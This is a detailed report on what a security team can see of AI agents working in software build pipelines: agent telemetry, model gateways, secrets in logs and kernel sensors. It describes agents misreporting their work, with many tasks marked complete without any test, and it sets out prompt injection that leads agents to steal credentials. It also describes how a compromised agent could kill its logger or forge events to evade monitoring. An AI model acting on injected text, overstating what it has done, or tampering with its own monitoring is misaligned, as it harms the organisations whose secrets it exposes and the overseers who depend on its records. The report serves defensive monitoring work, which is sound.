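# What security operations centres can see of AI agents while software pipelines run

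## Pipelines, AI agents and what a security operations centre watches

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Those systems include the pipeline that turns source code into running software, which most software companies automate. Since 2023, some of these companies have added AI agents to their pipelines. The agents review changes, sort bug reports, repair failed builds or release new versions, and they hold keys and tokens while they work. How much of this activity a SOC can see, and how soon, depends on records that several systems produce, often for purposes other than security.

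### Pipelines, runs and credentials

A pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software after a change. Engineers call the practice continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). They keep their code in a repository, a shared store with a history of every change, on a platform such as GitHub or GitLab. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it. The platform then starts the pipeline, which compiles the code, tests it and may publish the result. *AI in DevOps* (2026), from the programming-tools company JetBrains, treats the pipeline as a source of evidence, since teams use its test results and logs to decide whether a change is safe to release.

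A pipeline's instructions are kept in a workflow file, usually in the same repository as the code. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) explains that these files define triggers, jobs, steps and conditions. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe how GitHub's pipeline service uses them. An event, such as a new pull request, a new issue (a bug report or request) or a timer, starts a run, which is one execution of the pipeline. Each run contains one or more jobs, and each job goes to a runner, the machine or container that executes its steps in order. A step is either a shell command or a reusable component, called an action, that a stranger may have written. Many runners are used for only one job, after which the platform deletes the runner and all its files. This keeps builds clean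 but leaves investigators no runner to examine.

Most runs need credentials. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source infrastructure projects, pipelines hold credentials such as source-control tokens, registry credentials, cloud keys and signing keys, which are among the most powerful an organisation owns. An administrator can store a secret, such as an API key, in the platform's settings, and the platform then copies it into the run, commonly as an environment variable (a named value that programs on the runner can read). GitHub also issues a fresh repository token for each job. For cloud services, many companies use workload identity federation, usually over the OpenID Connect standard (OIDC). The run obtains a signed statement identifying its repository and workflow, presents it to the cloud provider and receives a short-lived token in exchange,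 so no permanent cloud key is needed.

A credential has little protection once it is on the runner. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that by default everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain, and secrets sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read.

### What reaches the SOC

SOC analysts work from telemetry and audit logs, and seldom look at a runner directly. Telemetry consists of records that running systems send out about their activity, while audit logs record who did what in a service and when. Both go into a SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores the records, lets analysts search them, and raises an alert when a combination matches a rule, such as one account signing in from two countries within an hour. The analyst decides whether the alert is real and can then disable the account,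 revoke a token or cut a machine off from the network.

Endpoint detection software runs on a machine and records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. It can often stop a program as well. Falco and Tetragon, two open-source tools, do similar work for containers. CNCF recommends them for detecting a shell that starts inside a container, an unexpected read of a secret, or an outbound connection.

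All of this works best on long-lived machines and people's accounts, because an analyst can learn what is normal for them. A runner may exist for only four minutes, and in that time a healthy build downloads hundreds of packages, starts many processes and uses credentials that would be alarming on a laptop. A conventional pipeline does much the same thing every time, which has helped the SOC, and an analyst who doubts a run can compare it with the workflow file.

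### How agents enter pipelines

A pipeline agent is a program that works inside a pipeline run and uses a language model to choose its own steps. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the loop that such programs follow: plan, select a tool, execute it, update the state, and repeat until the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses. A tool call is an action that the model asks the surrounding program to carry out, such as a shell command or an API request.

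An agent often starts when somebody opens a pull request or an issue, or leaves a comment. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) inferred the tasks of 9,265 agent workflows on GitHub and classed 38.4% as review, 34.4% as triage and 5.7% as implementing changes. Wang and colleagues reproduce, in simplified form, a typical small workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. The workflow pastes the title and body of each new issue into a prompt, the agent answers with a list of labels, and a second job applies them with a shell command.

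Code platforms also host agents. The agents in GitLab's April 2026 release can access the code, pipelines, issues and security findings already on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *GitLab 18.11 brings agentic AI to security fixes* (2026). GitHub offers Agentic Workflows, in which a developer writes the agent's instructions in ordinary prose under a short block of configuration, and a compiler turns both into a GitHub Actions workflow. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example in the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime, where agents can start running without a person triggering them. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates pipeline failures and files issues about them. Another reads those issues and submits attempted repairs as draft pull requests. A daily workflow then assesses the output of both agents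 and proposes edits to their instructions for a human to review.

Elsewhere the agent is one step in an otherwise conventional pipeline, which calls it from the command line as it would a test program. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) takes this furthest. One agent sorts failed tests into real and spurious failures, and another watches a trial release to a small share of users and decides whether to extend it or roll it back. The results are partly simulated, so the paper is better evidence of what engineers intend agents to do than of how well agents do it.

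Coding agents that work outside the pipeline also trigger it. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers 61,837 runs from 3,067 agent-written pull requests, about 20 runs per pull request. These runs execute code that an agent wrote, but an agent doesn't necessarily choose the steps inside them, and a SOC can treat them largely like any other run.

### How common pipeline agents are

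Published figures run from about 2% to 99%, mostly because they count different things.

In the most careful count of public code, Ogenrwot and colleagues copied 196,938 GitHub repositories in early October 2026, all with at least 300 commits and recent activity, and searched the history of their workflow files for signs of 12 named agents. They found agent workflows at some point in 6,345 repositories, or 3.2%, and in 4,598 at the latest snapshot. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had ever had one, about three times the 2.6% for older repositories. These counts come from declarations in files, so they don't show how often the agents ran, and the search could miss an agent called through a wrapper or from a workflow kept in another repository. Wang and colleagues earlier analysed 13,392 "agentic workflows" from 10,792 repositories, but that figure needs caution because they gathered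 the workflows by looking for references to actions that seemed AI-assisted. Of the 1,033 actions they could examine, they classed only 160 as agentic and 301 as using no language model at all.

Surveys measure organisations or people instead. In JetBrains' surveys, 73% of organisations used no AI in their pipelines in October 2025, and 78.2% of respondents said the same in January 2026. JetBrains attributed this to unclear benefits, distrust of the output and worries about data privacy. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises JetBrains' later survey, in which 48.8% used AI for at least one pipeline task but only 8% ran AI-powered steps inside a build or test. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports that 99% of organisations have agents that take autonomous or semi-autonomous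 actions in development pipelines, a figure from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

The 8% and 99% figures can both be accurate. A company with a thousand repositories counts towards the 99% as soon as one of them has an agent, and "semi-autonomous actions in development pipelines" is broad enough to include a coding assistant that opens pull requests. The repository count better indicates how many pipelines contain an agent, at least in public code. For a SOC in a large company, the chance that at least one pipeline contains an agent is much higher than 3%, though no source here measures it well.

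Pipelines that run agents are harder to find than they were. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that the share of new agent workflows using a vendor's dedicated action, which anyone can search for by name, fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest in the later quarter used direct command-line calls or GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The researchers also estimate that 44% of repositories that adopt an agent workflow have none a year later, so a list of pipeline agents will soon miss new agents and include ones that have been removed.

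### Steps chosen during the run

A reviewer can read a conventional workflow file to see which commands a run will execute, such as those that run the tests and upload the results. A workflow file for an agent gives it a goal instead. In the 1,248 Agentic Workflows files that Khelifi and colleagues studied, the instructions had a median length of 556.5 words, and much of the text covered which tasks to do, what to produce and when to hold back. The files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the addresses it contacts depend on the model and on what it reads during the run, so two runs of the same workflow file on the same change may differ.

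Agents differ from scripts only in degree. An ordinary build that installs a package also runs code that appears nowhere in the workflow file, and attackers have exploited this for years. The file still sets the trigger and can limit the agent's permissions. GitHub's Agentic Workflows also hold everything the agent tries to write until it has exited, then filter it with automatic checks. An author can, for instance, limit an agent to three pull requests per run. But Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 19% of workflows that start on an issue or comment explicitly declare the repository token's permissions. Where the file sets no tight limits, the records made during the run are the only account of what the agent did.

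Prompt injection makes those records matter to a SOC. It is text placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. Dehghantanha separates direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or other content that the agent will fetch. One of his examples is a line in a project's README file telling the AI to download and execute a program. Pipeline agents routinely read issues, pull requests, changelogs and build logs, and anyone can write an issue on a public repository. An agent that follows injected instructions can search the runner for secrets and then, as GitHub warns, send them to the web or encode them in a public comment. Attackers used pipeline agents against their owners in 2026. Model developers and workflow authors have no reliable way to prevent prompt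 injection, and only 9.4% of the workflows that Khelifi and colleagues labelled mention a defence in their instructions. The attack is awkward to detect because the agent acts with its own valid credentials, on a runner where it is supposed to be.

### What visibility means

An action by a pipeline agent is visible to a SOC when it is recorded, delivered, attributed and timely. All four conditions must hold, and each can fail while the others are met.

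*Recorded* means that some system made a record of the action. For example, when an agent's process reads an API key from an environment variable, the read prints nothing, so it doesn't appear in the run's log. Without a sensor on the runner, there is no record of it. GitHub added instrumentation to the agent's container in Agentic Workflows to audit this kind of access.

*Delivered* means the record reached the SOC. An agent program may write a full transcript of its tool calls to a file on the runner. Unless someone has arranged to copy the file elsewhere, the platform deletes it with the runner a few minutes later, and the SIEM never receives it.

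A record is *attributed* when an analyst can tie it to a particular run and a particular agent. But if an engineer lends an agent her personal access token and the agent deletes a branch, the platform's audit log records that the engineer deleted it. This practice is widespread if the Palo Alto Networks survey is right. Help Net Security reports that the survey found 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal tokens.

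*Timely* means that the record arrives while somebody can still act on it. If an agent copies a customer file out of cloud storage in the second minute of a four-minute run, and the audit log takes 15 minutes to reach the SIEM, even a complete and correctly labelled record reaches the analyst after the run has ended. The acceptable delay depends on the response. An analyst needs the record within seconds or a few minutes to stop a run, but revoking a stolen permanent key may still be worth doing the next day.

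### The illustrative job

One invented job serves as the example from here on. A company keeps a private repository on GitHub, and every pull request starts a run in which an agent reviews the change. The run gets a fresh runner, which the platform deletes afterwards. Its first step copies the proposed code onto the runner. Its second starts the agent with a page of instructions: read the change, run whatever tests seem useful, and post comments on the pull request. The agent can execute shell commands, and it has these credentials within reach:

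| Credential | How the run gets it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Stored secret, copied into an environment variable | Paid requests to the model provider |
| Repository token | Issued by the platform for this job | Reading the code, commenting on pull requests |
| Cloud role | Short-lived token, obtained through OIDC if the run asks for it | Reading one storage bucket, which holds test data |

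Employees and contractors write the pull requests, but some of the text in them, such as the changelog of an updated package, comes from outside.

Apart from the cloud role, the set-up is close to ones in real use. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection against pipeline agents, includes a reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude Code action that starts on a pull request and leaves the repository credentials on the runner after the code is copied. The reviewer's GitLab counterpart has a token in the job's environment and permission to run shell commands. In the invented job, most reviews don't need the test data, and nobody can tell from the workflow file whether the next one will.

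## What the agent itself reports: prompts, tool calls and API calls

The fullest record of the reviewing agent's work can come from the agent program, the software that surrounds the model, because every prompt, command and reply passes through it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent programs can both send records of this activity to a SIEM. This feature is off by default, and a company that turns it on receives little of the content until it changes other settings.

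### One turn, step by step

Suppose the invented job runs Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. A turn starts with an instruction and ends when the model stops calling tools. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* documents an event for almost every step in between. The table shows the main ones, for releases around version 2.1.287.

| Step | Event | Sent once export is on | Sent only with a further setting |
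|---|---|---|---|
| Input read | `user_prompt` | Length of the prompt | Text of the prompt |
| Request to the model | `api_request` (or `api_error`, `api_refusal`) | Model, duration, token counts, estimated cost, request identifier | Full request and response |
| Tool call proposed | None of its own | Nothing | The proposed call, inside the full response |
| Permission decision | `tool_decision` | Tool name, accept or reject, source of the decision | Command or other arguments |
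| Execution | `tool_result` | Success or failure, duration, type of error | Full command, error message |
| Result returned | `tool_result` | Size in bytes | Output, as part of a trace |

Every event has a timestamp and a session identifier. A prompt identifier links all the events that followed from one prompt, and another identifier links the decision on a tool call to the call's result.

Suppose the agent runs the project's tests with export on and all other settings at their defaults. The SIEM receives the length of the instructions, the size and cost of each model request, and a record that one shell command succeeded after 40 seconds and returned 9,000 bytes. A command that posted the repository token to a stranger's server would leave the same kind of record. To tell the two apart, the company has to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, which adds the full command.

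The text of an injected instruction is harder to recover. In this job it would probably arrive in a package's changelog, which the agent opens with a tool, so it would appear in a tool result rather than the prompt. Claude Code exports tool output only through its tracing feature, which is in beta and by default cuts each item at 60 KB. Logging the raw requests to the model also captures the text, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Those logs have the same 60 KB limit unless Claude Code writes the requests to files, which somebody must then copy elsewhere before the platform deletes the runner.

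The telemetry contains a separate event for each successful API call to the model and for each one that fails for good after several attempts. API calls to other services appear only as tool use. If the agent deletes a branch through GitHub's API from the command line, the telemetry contains a shell command. If it uses a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services, the telemetry contains a tool call. By default, Claude Code replaces the name of any tool the company itself has connected with the generic `mcp_tool`.

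Permission decisions are also easy to misread when nobody is present. A developer at a keyboard can approve or refuse a command, whereas an unattended session applies rules that somebody wrote beforehand. When a call in an unattended session matches a deny rule in personal settings, Claude Code records the source as `user_reject`, although no user rejected the call. Many other automatic decisions share the source `config`, which doesn't identify the rule that applied.

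Events can also be hard to attribute. When a developer signs in to Claude Code with a Claude account, every event includes her identity. The invented job authenticates with an API key instead, so its events identify only the installation and the session. On a runner that exists for a single job, neither identifier will mean much to an analyst. Administrators can use an environment variable to add their own labels to every event. A workflow can use this variable to add the run's identifier, and without that identifier the SOC will struggle to match these events to anything else.

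### A shared format with unsettled names

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both send their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for formatting and sending telemetry. The standard covers three kinds of record. A metric is a running number, such as tokens used, and can show a jump in activity but not its cause. An event describes something that happened at one moment. A trace is a tree of spans, and each span describes an operation with a start, an end and usually a parent span.

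In a Claude Code trace, the root span covers one prompt. Its children are model requests and tool calls, and each tool call has two child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. If a tool call starts a second agent to do part of the work, that agent's spans sit under that call. An analyst can therefore see which request led to which command without working it out from timestamps.

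Traces can also extend beyond the agent. An unattended Claude Code session reads a trace identifier from its environment, so a pipeline that already produces traces can include the agent's work in them. Claude Code also passes the identifier to the shell commands it runs, but a command adds spans to the trace only if its program contains code to do so. The trace may therefore include spans from a well-instrumented test suite, but it won't include any from a credential stealer.

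OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a record. The field names for generative AI start with `gen_ai.`, as in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. If every product followed the conventions, a SOC could write one rule for all its agents, but that isn't yet possible. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a study of coding-agent logs dated 29 October, lists the conventions as in development, so names and definitions can still change. Anthropic notes that the field for tokens written to a cache has already had two names.

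Products also differ in what they count. The conventions include cached tokens in the input total, while Claude Code leaves them out of its `input_tokens` field and sets no `gen_ai.usage` fields. A request with 2,000 new tokens and 90,000 cached ones would count as 92,000 under the conventions and 2,000 in Claude Code's field. Codex uses its own event names, starting with `codex.`. A SOC with both products has to translate each into common terms and check the translation after upgrades, because a rule that looks for an old field name never matches.

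### What each product exports

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a set of Codex events much like Claude Code's. One marks the start of a conversation and records the sandbox and approval policy in force, so an analyst can see what the agent was allowed to do. Others cover model requests, prompts, tool decisions and tool results. Codex withholds the text of prompts by default, as Claude Code does. It is less strict about output, and includes a snippet of what the tool returned in each tool result. This helps an investigator but can also put secrets in the log.

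| | Before any configuration | With export on and no further settings | Unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No export to the company | No prompt text, commands, arguments or tool output | `claude -p` exports the same kinds of event |
| Codex | No export to the company | No prompt text; a snippet of tool output | `codex exec` can export |
| Copilot agent in VS Code | Transcript on the developer's machine | Not comparable: the transcript includes prompts, messages and tool arguments | The evidence covers attended sessions only |

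Both command-line products can export telemetry in unattended runs. *OpenAI Codex CLI*, a set-up guide from the monitoring vendor Last9, shows `codex exec` running with export on. Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's software kit get the same data as Claude Code users because, as Anthropic explains, the kit runs the same program. But a product's telemetry may be missing in some modes. In April, *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server, which lets another agent call it as a tool. OpenAI may have fixed this since, so teams that use this mode should check.

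The last column for Copilot is based on the material Khan and Kumar K S studied. They collected all 45 Copilot agent transcripts on one author's workstation, which record real work between 23 April and 5 October 2026. The transcripts contain 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions. Each one holds the prompts, the agent's messages, and the start and completion of every tool call. This is more content than Claude Code or Codex exports by default, but it is stored in a file on one machine. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent works outside the editor and may record different things.

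GitLab's built-in agents need the same step-by-step check against GitLab's current documentation and a trial run. A company that instead calls Claude Code or Codex from a GitLab job can use the export settings described here, because those settings belong to the agent program, not to GitLab.

#### Getting the records off the runner

OpenAI says that Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining events when it shuts down. Last9 puts the usual delay at a few seconds, which is soon enough to act on the events during most runs. But if the platform kills the job abruptly, Codex may never send the last batch, which could contain the most important command.

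Configuration can also fail without any visible error in the SIEM. Claude Code can call a script to get the password for the collector, the server that receives telemetry. If the script fails, the company receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Claude Code ignores repository settings that would turn export on or redirect it, but it applies a setting that turns off a type of record, unless the administrator or the job's environment has set the same option. In the invented job, the author of a pull request controls the repository's settings files, so the workflow should set each export option explicitly.

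Long sessions run into size limits. In the Soei study, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and a monitoring tool that reread only the first 2 MiB of each file would have missed 48.1% of all transcript bytes. Khan and Kumar K S calculated this loss for a hypothetical tool with common limits; Copilot itself had kept the records. A pipeline run that lasts minutes is unlikely to hit the time limit, but it can easily exceed a size limit such as Claude Code's 60 KB, since one verbose test run may print more than that.

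#### How OpenAI uses its own logs

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally. Administrators fix the sandbox settings so that users can't override them. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex stores its login credentials in the operating system's keyring. Employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which also makes Codex activity available in a separate compliance log.

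When endpoint software raises an alert, for example because Codex started an unusual process, a second AI agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, tool calls, approvals, results and any network decision. It then passes its analysis to the security team. The analysis is meant to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. OpenAI says conventional logs show what happened but not why.

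This division of labour is sensible, and it is the strongest practical argument for collecting agent telemetry. However, OpenAI, which sells Codex, gives no figures for how many alerts the logs resolved or how often the triage agent was wrong. The set-up also suits developers' machines better than pipelines. A run that authenticates with an API key doesn't go through the ChatGPT sign-in, so its activity may not reach the compliance log. OpenAI's own configuration turns on logging of prompt text, but its public documentation advises customers to leave this off unless their policy explicitly permits storing it.

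### Model gateways as a second source

A model gateway is a server that forwards requests from a company's programs to the model providers, and it can log the time, caller, model and text of each request. The gateway runs on a different machine from the agent, so its log survives when the platform deletes the runner, and a command on the runner can't easily alter it.

A gateway that stores full requests can capture much of a turn, because the model's replies contain the tool calls it proposed and the next request contains the results that the agent program sent back. An analyst can therefore find an injected changelog in the gateway's log even if the agent program exported no content. The gateway doesn't monitor the commands as they run, and a command's own traffic to GitHub or a cloud service doesn't pass through it.

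Matching the two sources requires a shared identifier. In some configurations, Claude Code attaches a unique `x-client-request-id` header to each model request and records the same value in the `api_request` event. By default, Claude Code doesn't send its trace identifier to a company's own gateway, because some gateways reject headers they don't recognise, but a setting makes it do so.

The main weakness of a gateway is that programs can bypass it. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes how the monitoring company Datadog looked for AI applications outside its approved infrastructure and found agents and other applications sending requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. An inventory built from gateway traffic alone would have missed all of them. The paper doesn't give a number, and Datadog sells the tool it used, but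 the finding is easy to believe. A program can bypass the gateway whenever it holds a provider's key and the network allows a direct connection, and the invented job meets both conditions. A company can prevent this by keeping provider keys on the gateway and blocking direct connections from its runners to providers.

A gateway also becomes a target, because it handles every prompt and often the keys. Levine and colleagues recount that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that can serve as a gateway, on Python's public package index. A list of approved models wouldn't have shown which applications depended on LiteLLM. If a company uses a gateway as a security record, the SOC has to watch the gateway too.

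### Secrets in the log store

A SOC has good reason to want full content, since its analysts can't tell a test run from a theft using the default records. But that content can contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S searched their transcripts for strings that look like credentials, such as GitHub and AWS tokens, private-key headers and password assignments. They found matches in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Many could be false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence matches for real token formats, representing five distinct tokens.

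Only 44 of the records containing these strings were human prompts. Another 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments to tools, because agents repeat secrets they have seen and pass them into commands. Turning off prompt text, which both Claude Code and Codex do by default, would have removed only about 3% of the records. The full command, which is the field a SOC most needs, is one of the two places where most of the secrets appeared.

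These figures come from one developer's workstation. A pipeline may expose fewer secrets, because they are usually in environment variables that a command can refer to by name, or more, because an injected agent may print those variables on purpose. Any secret captured in the telemetry goes to a SIEM that many analysts can search and that may keep records for a year. Short-lived tokens limit the damage. In the invented job, the repository token expires soon after the job ends, but the model API key remains usable until somebody revokes it.

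Leaving content out at the source is the safest form of redaction and the least informative. The Soei prototype goes furthest with this approach. Before anything is stored, its filter drops prompts, messages, command text and tool output, replaces anything that resembles a credential in the remaining fields, and hashes file paths. The resulting log took up 20% of the space of the transcripts and contained no credential matches, although the patterns used to look for secrets would miss a password in an unusual format. An analyst could tell from the log that a tool call happened, in what order and whether it succeeded, but not what the command was.

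Masking keeps more information, because the company exports the command and has its collector replace recognisable tokens before forwarding the record to the SIEM. Pattern matching works well for tokens with a fixed prefix but badly for ordinary passwords, and an attacker can defeat it by encoding a secret before sending it. Rules based on field names can also go out of date. From version 2.1.287, Claude Code puts the prompt text in a second field, `prompt_text`, as well as in `prompt`, so a collector that deletes only `prompt` will still forward the text. Anthropic warns administrators to name both fields in their rules.

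Levine and colleagues point out that masking credentials inside the agent's own workflow is also difficult because an agent sometimes has to pass a credential to an authorised tool to do its job. Masking the stored copy avoids this problem, because the command has already run with the real value.

For a pipeline like the one in the example, the best starting point seems to be exporting full commands, with masking at the collector, and leaving tool output off. The SOC can then use the commands to tell tests from theft, and the export omits most file contents. However, injected text won't be in the SIEM, so an investigator who needs it must find it in the repository or a gateway's log. Whichever settings the company chooses, it should protect the log store as carefully as its secrets store.

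### What the agent requested and what ran

All of these records except the gateway's come from the program the SOC is trying to watch. They show what the model requested and what the agent program reported back, which can, for several reasons, differ from what the machine did.

In the simplest case, the request failed. Of 3,548 file edits in the Soei transcripts, 40 never succeeded, or about one in 90. A monitoring tool that counted an edit as done when the agent requested it would have shown changes that didn't exist. Logging the completion as well as the request solves this, and Claude Code logs the completion in `tool_result`. If a permission check in Claude Code rewrites a tool's input between the two records, the arguments in `tool_decision` may not match those in `tool_result`. An analyst should rely on `tool_result`, the later record.

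The agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence. Khan and Kumar K S examined 893 stretches of work in which the agent edited code, each running from one human prompt to the next. They estimate that 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without an independent check, such as a build or a test, after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks as completed after edits, and 186 of these (57.8%) had no check between the last edit and the claim of completion.

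The estimate depends on the rules used to recognise a check. An early version of the rules gave 42.1% because it missed informal checks, such as running the edited script. One author audited the rules on samples of 30. The prototype couldn't tell whether a check had passed, and all the data come from one developer and one product. For a SOC, the narrower lesson is that if the reviewing agent comments on a pull request that all tests passed, an analyst should look for the tool call that ran them before believing it.

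Some code runs before the model is involved. Datadog's researchers analysed a malicious skill that they had found in circulation. A skill is a package of instructions and commands that extends Claude Code. As Levine and colleagues describe it, Claude Code executed commands in this skill while preparing the text for the model, and those commands fetched the user's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker. The model then read the skill and refused to run it, but the attacker already had the token. An analyst with only the prompts and replies would have seen a refusal and might have concluded that the attack had failed.

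Even an accurate record of a tool call covers only the command itself. A test command can start dozens of programs, any of which may open files and connections, but Claude Code reports all of this as one shell command with one duration. Claude Code also doesn't pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so they send no telemetry of their own unless somebody has set them up to do so.

An agent that has followed an injected instruction may interfere with the record. It could run a shell command that stops the agent program before the program sends its last batch of events, since the command and the program share a trust domain by default. The agent could also send invented events if it finds the collector's address and password. The Soei log links each record to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, so changing a stored event breaks the chain. The prototype detected an altered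 record in a test. The hashes protect records after they are written, but can't show that the agent program recorded every event or recorded them accurately.

To check what an agent did, the SOC needs a record made outside the agent program. If the agent's log contains only a test command but the runner's operating system recorded a connection to an unknown server, the analyst should trust the operating system's record and use the agent's log to find out what led to the connection.

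## What the runner shows: processes, files and network traffic

To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sensor that records system calls works independently of the agent program and covers every program that a tool call starts, including those missing from the agent's log.

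### Recording activity in the kernel

On Linux, many sensors of this kind use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the running kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. The user attaches each program to a hook, such as the point where the kernel starts a new process, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that hook. Before accepting a program, the kernel's verifier checks that it will terminate and use memory safely. The program can store data in tables called maps. It sends its records through a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue, to an ordinary process that can forward them to the SIEM.

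Because the hook fires on every event, even a process that lives for a few milliseconds leaves a record. Other tools poll, listing the running processes at intervals, and *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) measured how often this misses a short process. A collector that polled every 20 milliseconds caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. One that polled every 500 milliseconds never caught it. The polling collector also lengthened three test workloads by medians of 62% to 409%. Test suites start many processes this brief, so whether a sensor uses kernel hooks or polling matters when a SOC chooses one for its runners.

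### One command, from tool call to connection

Suppose a contractor's pull request has changed a test helper so that it steals the model API key. The reviewing agent in the invented job then uses its shell tool to run `npm test`, the usual command for a JavaScript project's tests. A kernel sensor that covers processes, files and connections would record roughly the following.

| Step on the runner | Kernel record | Missing from the record |
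|---|---|---|
| The agent program starts a shell | New process, its parent, the command line | Identifier of the tool call |
| The shell starts npm, which starts the test program | More processes, each with its parent | Name of the workflow and step |
| The test program loads the project | Many file opens, each with a path | File contents |
| The helper opens `/proc/<number>/environ`, where Linux lists another process's environment variables | The path and the process that opened it | The key |
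| The helper starts `curl`, a program for web requests | The command line | Anything `curl` reads from a file or another program |
| `curl` connects to a server | Numeric address and port | Domain name, encrypted content |

The agent's own telemetry contains one shell command for all six rows. With the kernel records, an analyst can start at the connection and follow the chain of parent processes, called process lineage, back through `curl`, the test program, npm and the shell to the agent.

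Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports an early figure from Sysdig, which sells kernel-based monitoring. Sysdig counted about seven processes for every action an agent wrote in its log, but it gave the figure at a product launch without a sample or method. The figure is plausible, since the invented command alone started at least four processes, but an ordinary build also starts several per command. The ratio indicates how much detail an agent's log leaves out but doesn't measure how much of that detail is suspicious.

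A more careful thief would leave less evidence. Programs normally inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, so the helper may already have the key in its own memory. Reading it there requires no system call. If the helper then sends the key with the test program's built-in networking code instead of `curl`, the only suspicious kernel record is a connection. Detecting the read itself requires instrumentation inside the program or its container.

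#### The same connection at a proxy

A company can also record outgoing traffic by routing the runner's web requests through a proxy. Before sending anything over HTTPS, a program that uses the proxy sends it the name of the host to connect to. The proxy can therefore log the time, the domain and whether it allowed the connection, while the content stays encrypted.

In the invented theft, the kernel record identifies the process but gives only a numeric address for the server. The proxy log adds the domain name, though it doesn't identify the process. Together they show that a program started by the tests tried to reach a stranger's server. The proxy can also refuse the connection, which a sensor that only records can't do.

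To log full addresses or content, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, does this with a feature called SSL Bump. The runner must trust a certificate that the company controls, and every secret that passes through the proxy is readable there.

### Hosted, self-hosted and container runners

Where a job runs determines who can install a sensor. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) distinguishes runners on GitHub's servers from self-hosted ones on a company's own machines. Companies also run jobs in containers, often on a shared cluster.

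| Runner | Who can install a kernel sensor | What remains after the job |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-hosted virtual machine | The workflow's author, as a step in the job | Whatever the job uploaded or the sensor sent |
| Self-hosted machine that stays up | The company's administrators, before any job starts | Disk and local logs, until someone cleans them or a later job alters them |
| Container on the company's cluster | The cluster's administrators, on the host machine | The host's sensor records, but not the container's own files |

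A hosted job runs on a fresh virtual machine (*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, 2026), which the SOC doesn't manage. The SOC can ask developers to start a sensor in the job's first step, since jobs on GitHub's Linux runners can obtain administrator rights. But a pull request can change the workflow file, and if the contractor in the invented job had removed the sensor step, GitHub would run the job without it. The agent may also have administrator rights and could use them to stop the sensor. Sending records off the machine immediately would at least preserve those made before the sensor stopped.

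A company with self-hosted runners can build the sensor into the machine image and run jobs under an account that can't stop it. It can also change the runner software, as *Granite* (2025) shows. GitHub normally gives every step in a job the same token permissions, so one compromised component can use all of them. Granite modifies the self-hosted runner to enforce separate permissions for each step. In a test on 46 repositories, it preserved the behaviour of every job that ran on the unmodified runner, except one that it blocks by design. However, if a self-hosted machine serves many jobs, a malicious process or file from one job can remain when the next job runs.

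Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so one sensor on the host can cover all of them. The sensor has to record which container each process belonged to, and somebody has to be able to match that container to a run. If an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company can't install a sensor and depends on what the vendor provides. An agent's own audit records may also be lost when an isolated run ends. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the `agent exec` command deletes its temporary state directory by default, along with the audit evidence. For customers with its AI Governance licence, Docker keeps policy decisions and session events from its agent sandboxes for 90 days and can stream them to a SIEM.

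#### Why endpoint detection often falls short

A company could in principle run its existing endpoint software on self-hosted runners. On hosted runners, it would have to install and register the software for every job, on a machine that disappears minutes later. Many companies probably haven't done this, though the sources for this report give no figures.

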